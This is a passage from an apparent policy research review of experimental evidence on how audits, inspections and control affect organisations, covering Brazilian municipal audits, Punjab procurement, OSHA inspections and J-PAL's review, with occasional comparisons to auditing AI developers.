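Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 participants, using the original low and medium minimums. They largely confirmed that some agents do less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of making selfish agents contribute. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe the evidence from several countries as mixed, and suggest that a country's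 institutions may affect how its people react to control.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would feel in various imaginary workplaces. The answers were about as negative as those in the original study, even though the same people had reacted less strongly in the game. So they ran the game again with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did, and this time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when they have no money at stake. Surveys in which staff predict how an audit would demotivate them may therefore overstate the effect, since the respondents have no money at stake either.

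The source of the control may matter too. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a game with a third player, an investor, in which the principal can limit how generously the agent repays the investor. Control had hidden costs even though the principal and the agent stood to gain from the same outcomes, but the costs were smaller when the principal exercised control through impersonal rules. An engineer might react quite differently to a law that requires an audit of every large developer, which is fairly impersonal, than to a manager who responds to that law by reading that engineer's logs every evening.

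These games are good evidence that control can reduce voluntary effort even when it carries no penalty. They can't show how large the loss would be in an organisation, or whether it would last beyond the experimental session. They also contain nothing for an auditor to find, because the minimum is enforced automatically and no agent can fall short of it, break a rule by accident or hide a mistake. They therefore don't test the prediction that audits damage motivation for some time after they end.

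### Toys, soap and the Brazilian audit court

Brazilian municipalities often leave public money unspent, although their health services could use it. According to *State Paralysis*, a plan for an experiment with the officials who run municipal health departments, at least 15% of the money went unspent in almost 40% of yearly municipal health budgets between 2000 and 2019. One in five municipalities had this problem for ten years or more. One suspected cause is what Brazilians call *apagão das canetas*, or "blackout of pens", in which officials will not sign for spending because they fear scrutiny later. When the researchers asked local officials why money went unspent, the officials ranked practical difficulties and uncertainty about compliance above saving for later or waiting for an election.

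Mayors have some reason to worry. Within 15 years after their term, the Federal Audit Court had convicted almost 23% of the mayors elected in 2000 of mishandling public funds. Only 6% of the convictions included corruption charges. (The researchers' information for officials gives slightly different figures, more than 25% and 7%.) The average fine for a mayor with a single conviction was 12% of the mayor's salary, but 84% of these cases also brought an eight-year ban from elections and public sector jobs, which is surely the heavier penalty for a career politician.

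Some of the other 94% of convictions may involve real negligence rather than honest errors, and others may involve corruption, which is hard to prove, so a prosecutor may settle for an easier charge. Still, an official looking at these figures would conclude that being honest is not enough to avoid conviction.

To isolate that fear, the experiment presents officials with one of two versions of a useful policy. Measles vaccination in Brazil had dropped from nearly 100% of the target population in 2013 to about 66% in 2022, and the policy would give a children's kit to families who brought their children to a vaccination centre. The researchers tell every official that such rewards have worked well in many places, then randomly assign each official to hear about a kit of toys or a kit of hygiene items. The money for either kit would come from federal transfers that a municipality may spend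 only on health. Hygiene items clearly seem to qualify, and toys might too, but the guidelines are vague and change often, and the official is personally liable for getting it wrong.

In terms of the earlier example of the engineer and the optional test, the two kits keep the value of the action (b) roughly constant and raise the chance that an auditor later finds fault (p). This helps separate officials who avoid a purchase because it is risky from those who avoid it because it is useless, which would be hard to do in a study of real budgets.

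The researchers offer officials help in carrying out the policy, rather than the kits themselves, and measure how much they would give up for it. This help includes fitting the policy into the municipality's long-term plan and organising the staff for a vaccination campaign. Each official enters a lottery for R$8,000 (about $1,500) of office goods for the department and states the most that the department would pay for the help out of this prize. A computer then draws a price at random. A winning department gets the help and pays the drawn price if the stated amount is at least that high. Otherwise, it keeps the whole prize. Officials have no reason to misstate how much they value the help, because the amount they state affects only whether they buy it, not the price. For example, an official who values the help at R$3,000 but states R$2,000 would miss the chance to buy it for R$2,500 if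 the computer drew that price.

In a pilot with 178 municipal health heads in the state of Santa Catarina in April 2023, officials rated the two kits as equally effective but the toys as riskier, and they would pay 20% less for help with the toys. The plan reports no margin of error for that figure, and with so few officials it could be far from the true value. A 20% discount is also much less than a refusal, although the pilot's stakes were low for each official and real spending carries a risk of conviction.

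Fear of auditors is the most likely explanation, but the toys differ from the soap in other ways. For example, officials might also worry that a newspaper would mock a health department for buying dolls. The main study would help to settle this. Its plan called for about 700 health officials at a national congress in June 2025, with a random half receiving the conviction figures first. If officials fear the audit court, those figures should widen the gap between the kits, but they should have little effect on a fear of mockery. Another random group would hear of a version of the help that included guidance on writing the purchase documents and preparing a report that the audit court uses. The researchers expected this guidance to narrow the gap but not close it. That comparison is the most relevant to audit design because it measures how much of the damage from compliance uncertainty an organisation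 could undo with advice.

The pilot also found stronger effects where officials were better educated. If this result holds up, it would suggest that training alone does not solve the problem and that the most capable people may hold back the most. The experiment covers only one part of organisational capacity, the freedom to use judgement. It does not estimate how much corruption the audit court prevents, so it can't show whether Brazil has too much auditing overall.

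### Fewer approvals in Punjab

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, that changed how officials bought supplies. Each public office there has a procurement officer who does the buying. After buying printer paper, for example, the officer must take the paperwork to the Accountant General's office, which checks it against the rules and then either pays the seller or demands more documents. The power to withhold payment gives these monitors a great deal of influence. The government's stated aim is value for money, but officers reported that incomplete documents would hurt their careers more often than overpaying would.

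The researchers randomly divided 688 offices into four groups, and 587 of them took part. One group gained autonomy. Its officers received a cash balance of about $1,000 that they could spend without prior approval, and for everything else they received an official checklist of the documents that the monitor could lawfully demand. Another group could earn bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for achieving good value. A third group had both, and the fourth carried on as before.

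To measure performance, the team collected details of more than 21,000 purchases of 25 ordinary goods, such as pens and cleaning products, and compared prices for nearly identical items. Staff also visited offices at random to check that the goods matched the officers' descriptions. Autonomy lowered prices by 9% on average without lowering quality. Bonuses alone lowered them by 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. They estimated that the savings in the autonomy group alone would pay to run five schools or add 75 hospital beds.

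The effects varied widely between monitors. Some monitors left many of their approvals until the very end of the financial year, when an office's unspent budget is about to lapse. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20% under the slowest of these monitors and made no difference under prompt ones. Bonuses lowered prices by 6% under prompt monitors and had no effect under slow ones. Bandiera, Best and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance and call it exploratory, so the 9% average is the firmer result.

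They explain the pattern with a small model in which each officer or monitor is either good (serves the public) or bad (corrupt or lazy). A good monitor restrains a bad officer, but a bad monitor raises the price a good officer pays, perhaps by asking for a bribe or paying so late that sellers charge more. The prices here are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
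|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Bad officer | 120 | 110 | 125 |

If half the officers are bad, the average price without a monitor is 110. With monitors it is 105 + 15m, where m is the share of monitors who are bad, so monitoring lowers prices only when m is below one third. If monitors are no better than officers, so that m is one half, the average price rises to 112.5 and the government would save money by dropping the approvals. The paper's general result is that monitors who are only as good as the people they check make things worse, so monitors have to be better by some margin.

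Delays by monitors also seem to have discouraged officers from putting effort into procurement. Officers with autonomy spent more time on procurement when their monitor was slow. Looking for a cheaper seller is probably more worthwhile when nobody can hold up the purchase afterwards. The researchers roughly calculate that the changes in officers' time explain 62% of the effect of autonomy on prices.

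The experiment removed some of the checks before payment, but officers in the autonomy group still had their spending from the cash balance audited at the end of the financial year, with the same legal scrutiny as any other spending. The results are therefore evidence about advance approval and can't show that audits raise prices. If anything, they suggest that a government can safely relax advance approval when a later audit remains. A summary in VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020) recommends that combination, with a rigorous audit of completed purchases. No office in the experiment lost its later audit, so nobody knows whether officers would have handled their new freedom as well without one.

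The American AI laws do not require an official's approval before each release, so the 9% figure cannot be used to predict what their audits will cost. But if a company's managers responded to a coming audit by making a lawyer approve every departure from a test plan, its testers would face the kind of delay that the Accountant General caused in Punjab, which raised prices there. The checklist may be the more useful idea for AI audits, because officers in the control group had named unclear document requirements as one of the three main reasons for poor value. However, the experiment introduced the checklist and the cash together, so the effect of each is unknown.

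The autonomy measures ran for one year. VoxDev notes that over a longer period, more freedom might attract dishonest people to procurement jobs, and less power might change who wants to be a monitor. It is also far easier to assess the price of a pen than the quality of safety research. An AI developer that gave its testers more autonomy would have no equivalent list of 21,000 prices for checking whether they used that autonomy well.

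### Workplace safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator had not inspected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

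The team took its injury figures from insurance claims because it did not trust the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order the firm to fill them, so a firm that has become safer can appear more dangerous after an inspection. Levine notes that in the late 1980s the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. Those plants had probably become more honest rather than more dangerous. This suggests that penalties can improve the records an organisation keeps, at least when the fine is for leaving a fault out of them.

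Levine and colleagues also tested whether inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found no sign of harm to credit ratings, and none of the changes in employment, payroll or sales was statistically significant.

| Outcome | Estimated change after inspection | 95% confidence interval |
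|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The employment figures make serious job losses unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker, because the data are compatible with an 8% fall, which would hurt most firms. "No detectable loss" is accurate, but for sales this is in good part because the estimate is imprecise.

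In the study, the regulator picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Reviewers for the U.S. Department of Labor therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the causal evidence as moderate. But they also found that the two groups had similar trends before the inspections, which makes it likely that at least part of the improvement came from the inspections.

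The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by a true lottery. Each year, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked workplaces by injury rate. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, a computer randomly chose which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. Workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over the inspection year and the next three years, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

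The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. The two estimates are closer than they look. The 3% is the average effect of being chosen in the lottery, whether or not inspectors visited. The published paper's appendix shows that after four years inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, so comparing the two groups understates the effect of a visit. The published figure also covers a longer period.

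The federal study relied on injuries that workplaces reported themselves, whereas the California study used insurance claims. A manager who wanted to avoid another visit might report fewer injuries without preventing any. The researchers tried to limit this problem by counting only injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to hide, and OSHA checked a random sample of reports against the workplaces' logs. Insurance claims are still the better protection against this error, but each study makes up for a weakness in the other.

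Together, these studies are the strongest experimental evidence against the claim that compliance audits generally weaken the organisations they examine. The inspectors checked compliance with rules, found violations and could impose fines, and the workplaces became safer with no clear loss to the business. Improved safety in a factory is also a fair comparison for an AI developer's improved control of dangerous faults.

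It is less certain how far this applies to a penalty-focused audit, because OSHA's inspectors gave help as well as fines. Inspectors arrived unannounced, walked through the workplace and then met the managers to discuss violations and the strengths and weaknesses of their safety system. OSHA issued the fine a few weeks later and often reduced it if the workplace had fixed the violation immediately. Levine suggests that compliance could improve because firms fixed violations, learned from the inspector or became more aware of safety. Neither study separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the fines.

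Some of the benefit may have come from learning. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Organizational and geographic spillover effects*, a summary of a related study, reports that inspecting one site of a larger company reduced the rate of serious injuries at its sister sites by 2.2% on average. This could be because managers passed on what the inspector told them, but it could equally be because they expected another inspection.

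Physical hazards are also easy to inspect. A missing guard on a saw is easy to see, the rule about it is clear, and the firm can usually fix it within days. In the model of the engineer who can avoid faults by taking more care, a penalty should improve work under these conditions. These conditions are largely missing when an AI auditor asks whether a team "adequately" considered a risk.

An average over many workplaces can hide harm to some of them. Watson, who studied surprise OSHA inspections, notes that there is little evidence on how enforcement affects noncompliant plants, which have the most to change. The benefits do vary. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly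 as many, which fits the prediction that audits help most where there is most to fix.

Neither study directly measured the effects on people's work, such as how many hours managers spent preparing for inspectors, whether safety officers resigned or whether foremen stopped trying unusual solutions. A firm with 34 employees, the average in the California sample, could lose a good deal of its manager's time without any visible effect on its payroll. Any such losses, though, were not large enough to stop the firms becoming safer.

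### What J-PAL's studies measured

The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reviewed a wider set of audit studies in *Increasing accountability and reducing corruption through government audits* (2020). The review covers 20 randomised evaluations and one quasi-experiment, a study that compares similar groups that researchers did not assign. It finds that audits tend to hold politicians to account, reduce the misuse of public money and improve compliance with laws. They worked better where a court or regulator could punish offenders. In several countries, people also paid more tax when letters mentioned the threat of an audit than when letters appealed to their conscience. These findings support the basic argument for deterrence.

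Most of these studies, however, are about people who owe something to the state, and very few look at how well an organisation does its work.

| Whom the studies examined | Number of studies | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | 10 | Tax declared or paid |
| Local governments and public projects | 8 | Votes, corruption, missing money; in single studies also road quality, health care quality and local business activity |
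| Firms and traders under environmental rules | 2 | Pollution, accuracy of audit reports, illegal fish sales |
| Tax inspectors | 1 | Revenue collected, bribes taken |

As J-PAL describes them, none of the 21 studies measured staff time, resignations, the use of judgement or willingness to admit mistakes. That omission is reasonable in the ten studies of taxpayers, since tax audits are meant to make returns more honest. But those ten, about half of the review, are almost no help in judging whether audits weaken a testing team.

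In Indonesia, a sharp increase in the chance of an audit reduced the amount of money missing from village road projects. Each audit cost about $500 and raised the value of the roads by an average of $1,165, and the villages were $245 better off after all costs and transfers. Because the roads improved, the audits are unlikely to have greatly reduced the villages' ability to build them. This evidence is indirect, but it concerns results rather than paperwork, and it comes from a place where missing money was a large part of the problem.

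In Brazil, a temporary rise in the risk of an audit reduced corruption in local purchasing but did not improve the quality of health care. J-PAL's explanation is that the authorities could identify and punish a corrupt buyer but could not tell which official was responsible for poor care. The result could also mean that audits helped health services in some ways and hindered them in others, and a measure of quality alone cannot show which explanation is right.

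In Pakistan, the government let tax inspectors and their staff keep a share of the additional revenue they collected. After two years, the growth of property tax revenue had risen by 46%, but the inspectors also took more in bribes, because the new incentive to collect tax gave them more bargaining power with taxpayers. Measuring only revenue would have made the policy look like a complete success.

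## Brazil's random audits of municipalities

The Brazilian study in J-PAL's review examined part of a much larger programme of penalty-focused audits. From 2003 to 2015, the federal government held 40 public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit, and its auditors visited about 1,900 of them. Researchers have used these lotteries to study the audits' effects on corruption, spending, hiring and deaths, which makes it possible to compare the gains and losses from a single set of audits.

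### How the programme worked

*Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection* (León and Santos, 2024) describes how auditors from the Office of the Comptroller General, a separate body from the Federal Audit Court in the "State Paralysis" experiment, carried out the audits. Each lottery usually picked about 60 municipalities. Large cities and recently audited towns were exempt. Ten to fifteen auditors then spent one or two weeks in each chosen town, checking whether officials had followed the rules for spending federal transfers. The agency published every report, prosecutors received a copy, and local radio stations and newspapers covered the findings. The most common legal outcomes were officials being suspended or dismissed and mayors losing office. Depending on the state, a town had a 9% to 26% chance of an audit during a mayor's four-year term.

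Honest officials had reason to worry too. *The Dark Side of the Contract* (Lichand and Fernandes, 2019) reports that auditors tended to treat purchasing mistakes as corruption, and that an official convicted of corruption had to repay the money personally or go to prison. A mayor could dispute a report, and the auditors sometimes came back to check. But the auditors gave little credit for good services and, unlike OSHA's inspectors, little help in correcting faults.

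The lottery made audited and unaudited towns comparable, but it did not randomise which companies sold to those towns or how close the towns were to each other, which matters for some of the findings below.

### Less corruption, more qualified staff and fewer child deaths

*Effects of Anti-Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality* (Ramos, Nichter and colleagues, 2022) reports that Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 7.9% less corruption in towns that had already been audited. Their measure counts the irregularities that auditors classed as moderate or severe, so the fall could reflect tidier paperwork as well as less theft. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied the temporary rise in audit risk that J-PAL describes and also found less corruption, which suggests that the threat of an audit alone deterred some of it.

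León and Santos examined skilled staff, one of the five parts of organisational capacity. They used employment records to compare audited towns with 3,359 that were never audited. On average, an audit raised the number of qualified municipal employees by 4.4% and left the number of unqualified ones unchanged. The increase was 8.4% in front-line jobs such as teaching, medicine and nursing. Mayors also gave a smaller share of jobs to their campaign donors, which is a sign of less patronage.

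The improvement came entirely from audits that found above-average corruption or that affected mayors who could still stand for re-election. León and Santos take this as evidence that mayors hired better people because they feared the voters. Staff employed by the state and federal governments, whom mayors do not hire, did not become better qualified. The pattern also fits the prediction that audits help most where abuse is common. Managers at an AI developer do not face voters, so audits would have to pressure them in some other way, perhaps through customers or the board.

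"Qualified" here means having the education the job requires. León and Santos show that schools with more qualified teachers have better test scores, but this is only a correlation, and better schools may attract more qualified teachers.

Child mortality is a more direct measure of results. Ramos and colleagues used death records from 2001 to 2015 and estimated that an audit reduced a town's annual deaths by 0.34 among infants and 0.48 among children under five, or about 5% and 6%. An earlier version, *Effects of Randomized Corruption Audits on Early-Life Mortality in Brazil* (Nichter, Ramos and colleagues, 2020), estimated a 7.3% fall in infant deaths. The later version uses a method better suited to audits that start in different years, and it has a wider margin of error, from about 1% to 9%.

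More detailed findings make the result more believable. Deaths from preventable causes fell, while deaths from other causes did not change. Each year, about seven more women per audited town made at least seven prenatal visits. The benefits went mostly to nonwhite families, who already had worse access to care. The fall in child deaths grew over time, from no clear effect in the first year to 0.56 fewer deaths in the fifth and 0.84 fewer in the tenth.

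One weakness is that Ramos and colleagues analysed the number of child deaths rather than the death rate. Child deaths were falling across Brazil, so towns that started with more of them could have had a larger fall even without audits. In 2001 and 2002 the audited towns had 1.7 more child deaths a year (the national average was 9.8), although the difference was not statistically significant. A higher starting number probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Nichter and colleagues allowed for the number of births and also found a fall.

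### Smaller contracts and cautious mayors

Lichand and Fernandes suspected that officials would respond to audits by buying less. They obtained about three million yearly records of payments by 644 municipalities in São Paulo state between 2011 and 2015, and sorted them by whether the officials, the vendor, both or neither had experienced an audit.

Spending was lower where only the officials had experienced an audit. The paper's introduction gives a fall of up to 29%, but the detailed results give 12.6% for contracts funded by state and federal transfers and 43.4% for those funded by the town itself. These last two figures are changes in logarithms, and the second equals a fall of about 35%. Where only the vendor had experienced an audit, in another town, spending was higher by roughly 26% on contracts funded by transfers and 9% on those funded by the town. Lichand and Fernandes conclude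 that vendors took their business to towns where officials were still willing to buy.

The large fall applies to only 1.4% of the records, those that combine audited officials with a vendor that had not experienced an audit. The group in which spending rose is about thirty times as large. The figures measure how much a town paid each vendor, so they miss any purchase that an official never started.

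The comparison has a more serious problem. A vendor already working in a town when the auditors came counts as having experienced the audit, so any other vendor in that town must have arrived later. The untouched contracts used for comparison, however, include long-standing ones. Towns probably give newcomers smaller contracts at first, which would look like a fall in spending even if audits had no effect.

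The apparent rise in other towns has a similar weakness. If a third of towns have had an audit, a vendor that serves one town has a one-in-three chance of having experienced an audit, while a vendor that serves ten has a 98% chance. The vendors with audit experience will mostly be large companies, which may win larger contracts anyway. The main analysis adjusts for differences between towns but not between vendors.

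Lichand and Fernandes have a second source of evidence that avoids these problems. They used audit reports on health programmes across Brazil to compare programmes that mostly buy things with programmes that mostly pay wages. After an audit within 75 kilometres the year before, the amounts auditors examined fell by about 30% in purchasing programmes relative to wage programmes. These amounts are only a rough guide to what a town spends, but this different kind of evidence is consistent with the first.

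Diaz (2023) studied whole municipal budgets in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash*. He found that mayors who could stand for re-election spent 2.5% less in election year if their town had been picked for an audit during their term, and 7% less if the audit came in the election year itself. He suggests that mayors cut back so that auditors would have less to find before the vote, which would be defensive behaviour.

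Diaz tested two other explanations. The federal government might have cut a town's transfers after a bad report, but this should have affected all mayors equally, and those who could not stand again showed no clear fall in spending overall. Residents might have refused to pay local taxes, but that would have reduced spending a year later. But Diaz had originally expected mayors to spend more and developed the electoral explanation after seeing the opposite, which makes it less convincing than if he had predicted the result.

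Lower spending also doesn't necessarily harm the public. If a town stops paying double for medicine, its spending falls and its patients lose nothing. Spending fell most in contracts where the vendor had billed more than the planned amount, which suggests that at least some of the reduction was harmless. However, Lichand and Fernandes point out that much of the unspent money sat in municipal accounts. Researchers have to look at the services themselves to tell whether the public lost out.

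### Overcharging that moved to other towns

If vendors move, their misconduct may move with them. This would be displacement, a shift of misconduct from what auditors check to what they don't. Lichand and Fernandes looked for it by counting contracts in which the vendor billed more than the town had planned to pay, which happened in about 5% of cases.

Their calculation is easiest to follow with 10,000 contracts funded by transfers.

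| Who had experienced an audit | Contracts | Change in the chance of over-invoicing | Change in over-invoiced contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | 142 | −2.5 percentage points | −3.6 |
| Vendor only | 4,475 | +0.3 percentage points | +13.4 |
| Both | 2,490 | −0.3 percentage points | −7.5 |
| Total | 7,107 | | about +2.4 |

Without audits, about 372 of these 7,107 contracts would have been over-invoiced, so the overall change is a rise of 0.65%. An analysis that ignored the vendors' movements would have shown a fall of 6%. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

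The total depends heavily on the 0.3 in the second row, which is not statistically significant. If it were 0.2, the table would show a small fall. A stricter definition, which excludes cases where the town later raised its planned amount, gives a clearer net rise of almost 10% for contracts that towns funded themselves. The total amount over-invoiced seems to have fallen, though this change is also not statistically significant. These results suggest that displacement may have cancelled much of the local improvement. They give weaker support to the claim in the paper's summary that audits raised the chance of over-invoicing overall.

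Auditing only some organisations could still push problems into the ones that aren't audited. In AI, a contractor that dislikes scrutiny could leave a large developer for one below the revenue threshold. The large developer's audit record would then improve while the problem continued at the smaller one.

### Fear of mistakes or lost chances for graft

Officials might buy less after an audit because honest ones fear punishment for a mistake, in which case the audit causes a loss of useful judgement. Corrupt officials may also stop organising purchases if they can't take a share of the money, which would mean that graft had been motivating some of the work. Economists call this effect of graft "greasing the wheels".

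Lichand and Fernandes set this out in a model. Let G be the satisfaction or reward an official gets from providing the service, c the effort of arranging the purchase, p the chance that auditors come and find any fault, R the punishment, and ε the chance of an honest mistake. An honest official will buy if

G − c > p·ε·R

A corrupt official who would also receive a kickback k will buy if

G − c + k > p·R

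A higher p discourages both types of official, so it's impossible to tell from the fall in spending which type is responsible. Lowering ε, however, directly helps only honest officials.

Suppose R is 100 and ε is 0.3 (these numbers are invented). An honest official gains 5 from a purchase, net of effort. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected punishment rises from 3 to 6, and the official stops buying. Training that halves ε brings the expected punishment back to 3, and the official buys again. A second official does not care about the service, so G − c is −5, but can expect a kickback of 20, for a total gain of 15. The same rise in p increases this official's expected punishment from 10 to 20, so this official also stops buying, with or without training.

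A second lottery made it possible to test this. Between 2006 and 2014, the Comptroller General offered training in public management to towns of under 50,000 people and chose among the applicants by lot. Neighbouring towns could also attend later. Lichand and Fernandes compared eligible towns that had received the training with those that had not.

| Outcome | Result in trained towns |
|---|---|
| Data-entry mistakes in contracts funded by the town | 3.7 percentage points lower, from about 20% |
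| Over-invoicing in new contracts | 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points lower, from about 5% |
| Spending in new contracts | No clear change on transfers; about 23% lower on the town's own money |
| Fall in spending after an audit | No smaller than in untrained towns |
| Extra business for vendors arriving from audited towns | Less than 60% of the increase in untrained towns |

The training clearly reduced mistakes, but after an audit, trained officials cut spending at least as much as untrained ones. If fear of mistakes had been the main reason for buying less, trained officials should have kept buying. This is the most direct test of the theory, and it does not support the idea that better-trained staff will be less afraid.

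The evidence for fear is more indirect. In the model, vendors offer to prepare the complicated paperwork in return for an unfair advantage, and an official who can do the paperwork alone needs them less. Consistent with this, vendors from audited towns won less new business where officials had training, and over-invoicing by these vendors rose only in towns where officials had none.

The graft explanation also had some support. After audits, over-invoicing in existing relationships rose more in trained towns. Lichand and Fernandes suspect that trained officials had become better at judging which contracts were unlikely to attract attention. They conclude that both fear and lost graft played a part, which is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

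The training also changed more than ε. It covered ethics as well as procedure, and the agency that ran the audits taught it, so officials may have come away more aware of the danger. This could explain why training failed to restore spending even if many officials were honest and afraid. A course from someone who couldn't punish them might have worked better. The "State Paralysis" pilot also gave reason to doubt that training alone removes the fear.

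### The conflict over health

In the same paper, Lichand and Fernandes report that audits made health services worse, which seems to contradict the fall in child deaths. After a nearby audit, hospital beds per person fell by 13% and vaccination coverage fell by 1.6 percentage points. Auditors also recorded about 21% more problems such as long queues and patient complaints, though this result was only weakly significant. Programmes that relied on staff rather than purchases showed no change in medical consultations or the share of people covered by family doctors.

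| | Ramos and colleagues | Lichand and Fernandes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The town's own audit, in any earlier year | Any audit within 75 km, one or two years earlier |
| Places and years | Towns of up to 500,000 people, 2001–2015 | Services: audited towns, 2003–2007. Deaths: apparently all of Brazil, 2004–2015 |
| Follow-up | Up to ten years | Up to two years |
| Child deaths | 6% fewer | Slightly more, not statistically significant |
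| Care | More women with at least seven prenatal visits | Fewer hospital beds and vaccinations, no change in consultations |

The findings on child deaths conflict less than they first appear to, because the evidence for a fall is stronger than the evidence for a rise. Lichand and Fernandes found a very small rise of 0.015 standard deviations, and even two consecutive years of nearby audits had no statistically significant effect. Their clearest result for deaths is a similarly small rise in preventable deaths at all ages, which is significant only by a lenient standard.

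The location and period of the mortality data explain little. According to a note in the paper, the data on deaths cover São Paulo from 2011 to 2015, but 644 towns over five years would give only 3,220 observations, and the analysis has more than 66,000. That number fits the coverage implied by the main text, which is the whole country from 2004 to 2015, so the two teams probably analysed many of the same deaths. The figures on services come from a much smaller sample. The result for hospital beds, for example, is based on 302 observations.

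The definition of exposure probably explains more. In any one year, a town is far more likely to have an audit within 75 kilometres than to be audited itself. A nearby audit may frighten the town's officials and lead its vendors to move, but it doesn't expose corruption by the town's own mayor or give its voters a report. An audit could therefore help the audited town and harm its neighbours.

If so, the estimated benefit to audited towns would be too large. Suppose two neighbouring towns would each have had 10 child deaths, and an audit of the first lowers its number to 9.6 but raises the second's to 10.1. Comparing the two would suggest that the audit prevented 0.5 deaths, although it prevented only 0.4 in the audited town and 0.3 overall. But Avis, Ferraz and Finan found that corruption fell in neighbouring towns as well, and if this saved children's lives there, the comparison would underestimate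 the benefit.

Lichand and Fernandes's study has the reverse problem. It compares towns with and without a recent audit nearby, but the second group includes towns that were themselves audited years before. If audits slowly improve health, those earlier audits will have raised health in the comparison group, making recent audits look harmful.

When effects are measured may matter just as much. Ramos and colleagues found no clear effect after one year and the largest effect after ten, while Lichand and Fernandes looked only at the first two years. Other research is also consistent with slow improvement. Diaz reports that Zamboni and Litschig found no short-run change in health care quality after audits in 2009, whereas Funk and Owen (2020) found better health, sanitation and education services up to six years after audits in 2004. Officials can postpone a purchase immediately, but replacing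 a mayor or recruiting better nurses takes years. If AI audits work similarly, an evaluation after the first year would capture most of the disruption and little of the benefit.

The two teams also measured different kinds of care. Towns have to buy hospital beds, while prenatal visits depend mainly on staff, and León and Santos found that audits increased the number of qualified health workers. A town could easily have fewer beds but better prenatal care, and the prenatal care might matter more to newborns.

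These explanations don't show why child deaths did not rise noticeably if vaccination really fell, unless the fall was too small or too brief to matter. They also don't show how audits saved lives. Ramos and colleagues suggest that less money was stolen from health budgets and that voters chose better mayors, but they did not test either idea. They report that Avis, Ferraz and Finan found no change in total health spending, but those figures came from planned budgets and could include money that towns never spent. A study that separated the effects of a town's own audit from those of its neighbours' audits, and followed both for ten years, would resolve much of the disagreement.

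### Better hiring and a less attractive career

The evidence on staff also seems contradictory. According to León and Santos, Xun (2024) found that audits reduced the share of high-ability students who became civil servants. Yet the number of qualified municipal employees rose.

Both findings can be true because qualified recruits are not always able ones. Suppose a town hires 40 graduates a year, 10 of whom were among the best students in their class. After an audit, the mayor gives fewer jobs to campaign donors and hires 44 graduates, but only 7 are top students. The number of graduates hired rises by 10%, but the share who were top students falls from 25% to 16%. Recruitment would appear to have improved in a study that counted degrees and worsened in one that used exam results.

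Pay may connect the two findings. León and Santos found that towns paid newly hired qualified staff more after an audit, which they interpret as an effort to attract better people. The higher pay could also be compensation for a job that had become riskier. In that case, part of the money that audits saved would have gone towards persuading people to accept the risk of being audited. The wage data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

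León and Santos report that Gonzales (2021) found more hiring after audits but no improvement in public services, which suggests that the hiring was inefficient. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2022) looked only at 2001 to 2004 and found that audited towns needed fewer employees to provide a given level of service. The first lotteries took place in 2003, so their result covers at most the first two years of the programme. Towns might well cut unnecessary jobs soon after an audit and recruit more teachers and nurses later, but this would not explain why Gonzales found no improvement in services.

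León and Santos object that services are a poor test of hiring, because audits also affect federal transfers, tax payments and the local economy. Good recruits could improve a clinic while a cut in transfers made it worse, leaving no visible change. This is a reasonable defence of their focus on qualifications, but it means they have not shown that the new staff did better work. The results described here also don't show whether the talented graduates who chose other careers would have done these jobs better than the people the towns hired.

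## Natural experiments in procurement, city finance, policing and hospitals

Brazil chose whom to audit by lottery, but few other governments do. Elsewhere, researchers rely on natural experiments, in which a rule or sudden change outside their control affects some organisations but not similar ones. For example, an audit agency may use a cutoff score that makes offices just above it much more likely to be audited than nearly identical offices just below it. Researchers have used natural experiments to study purchasing in Chile, city budgets in New York State, policing in Los Angeles, local government in China and hospital admissions across the United States. Oversight did harm in some of these places and good in others, and differences in what it punished help explain why.

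### Chile's auctions

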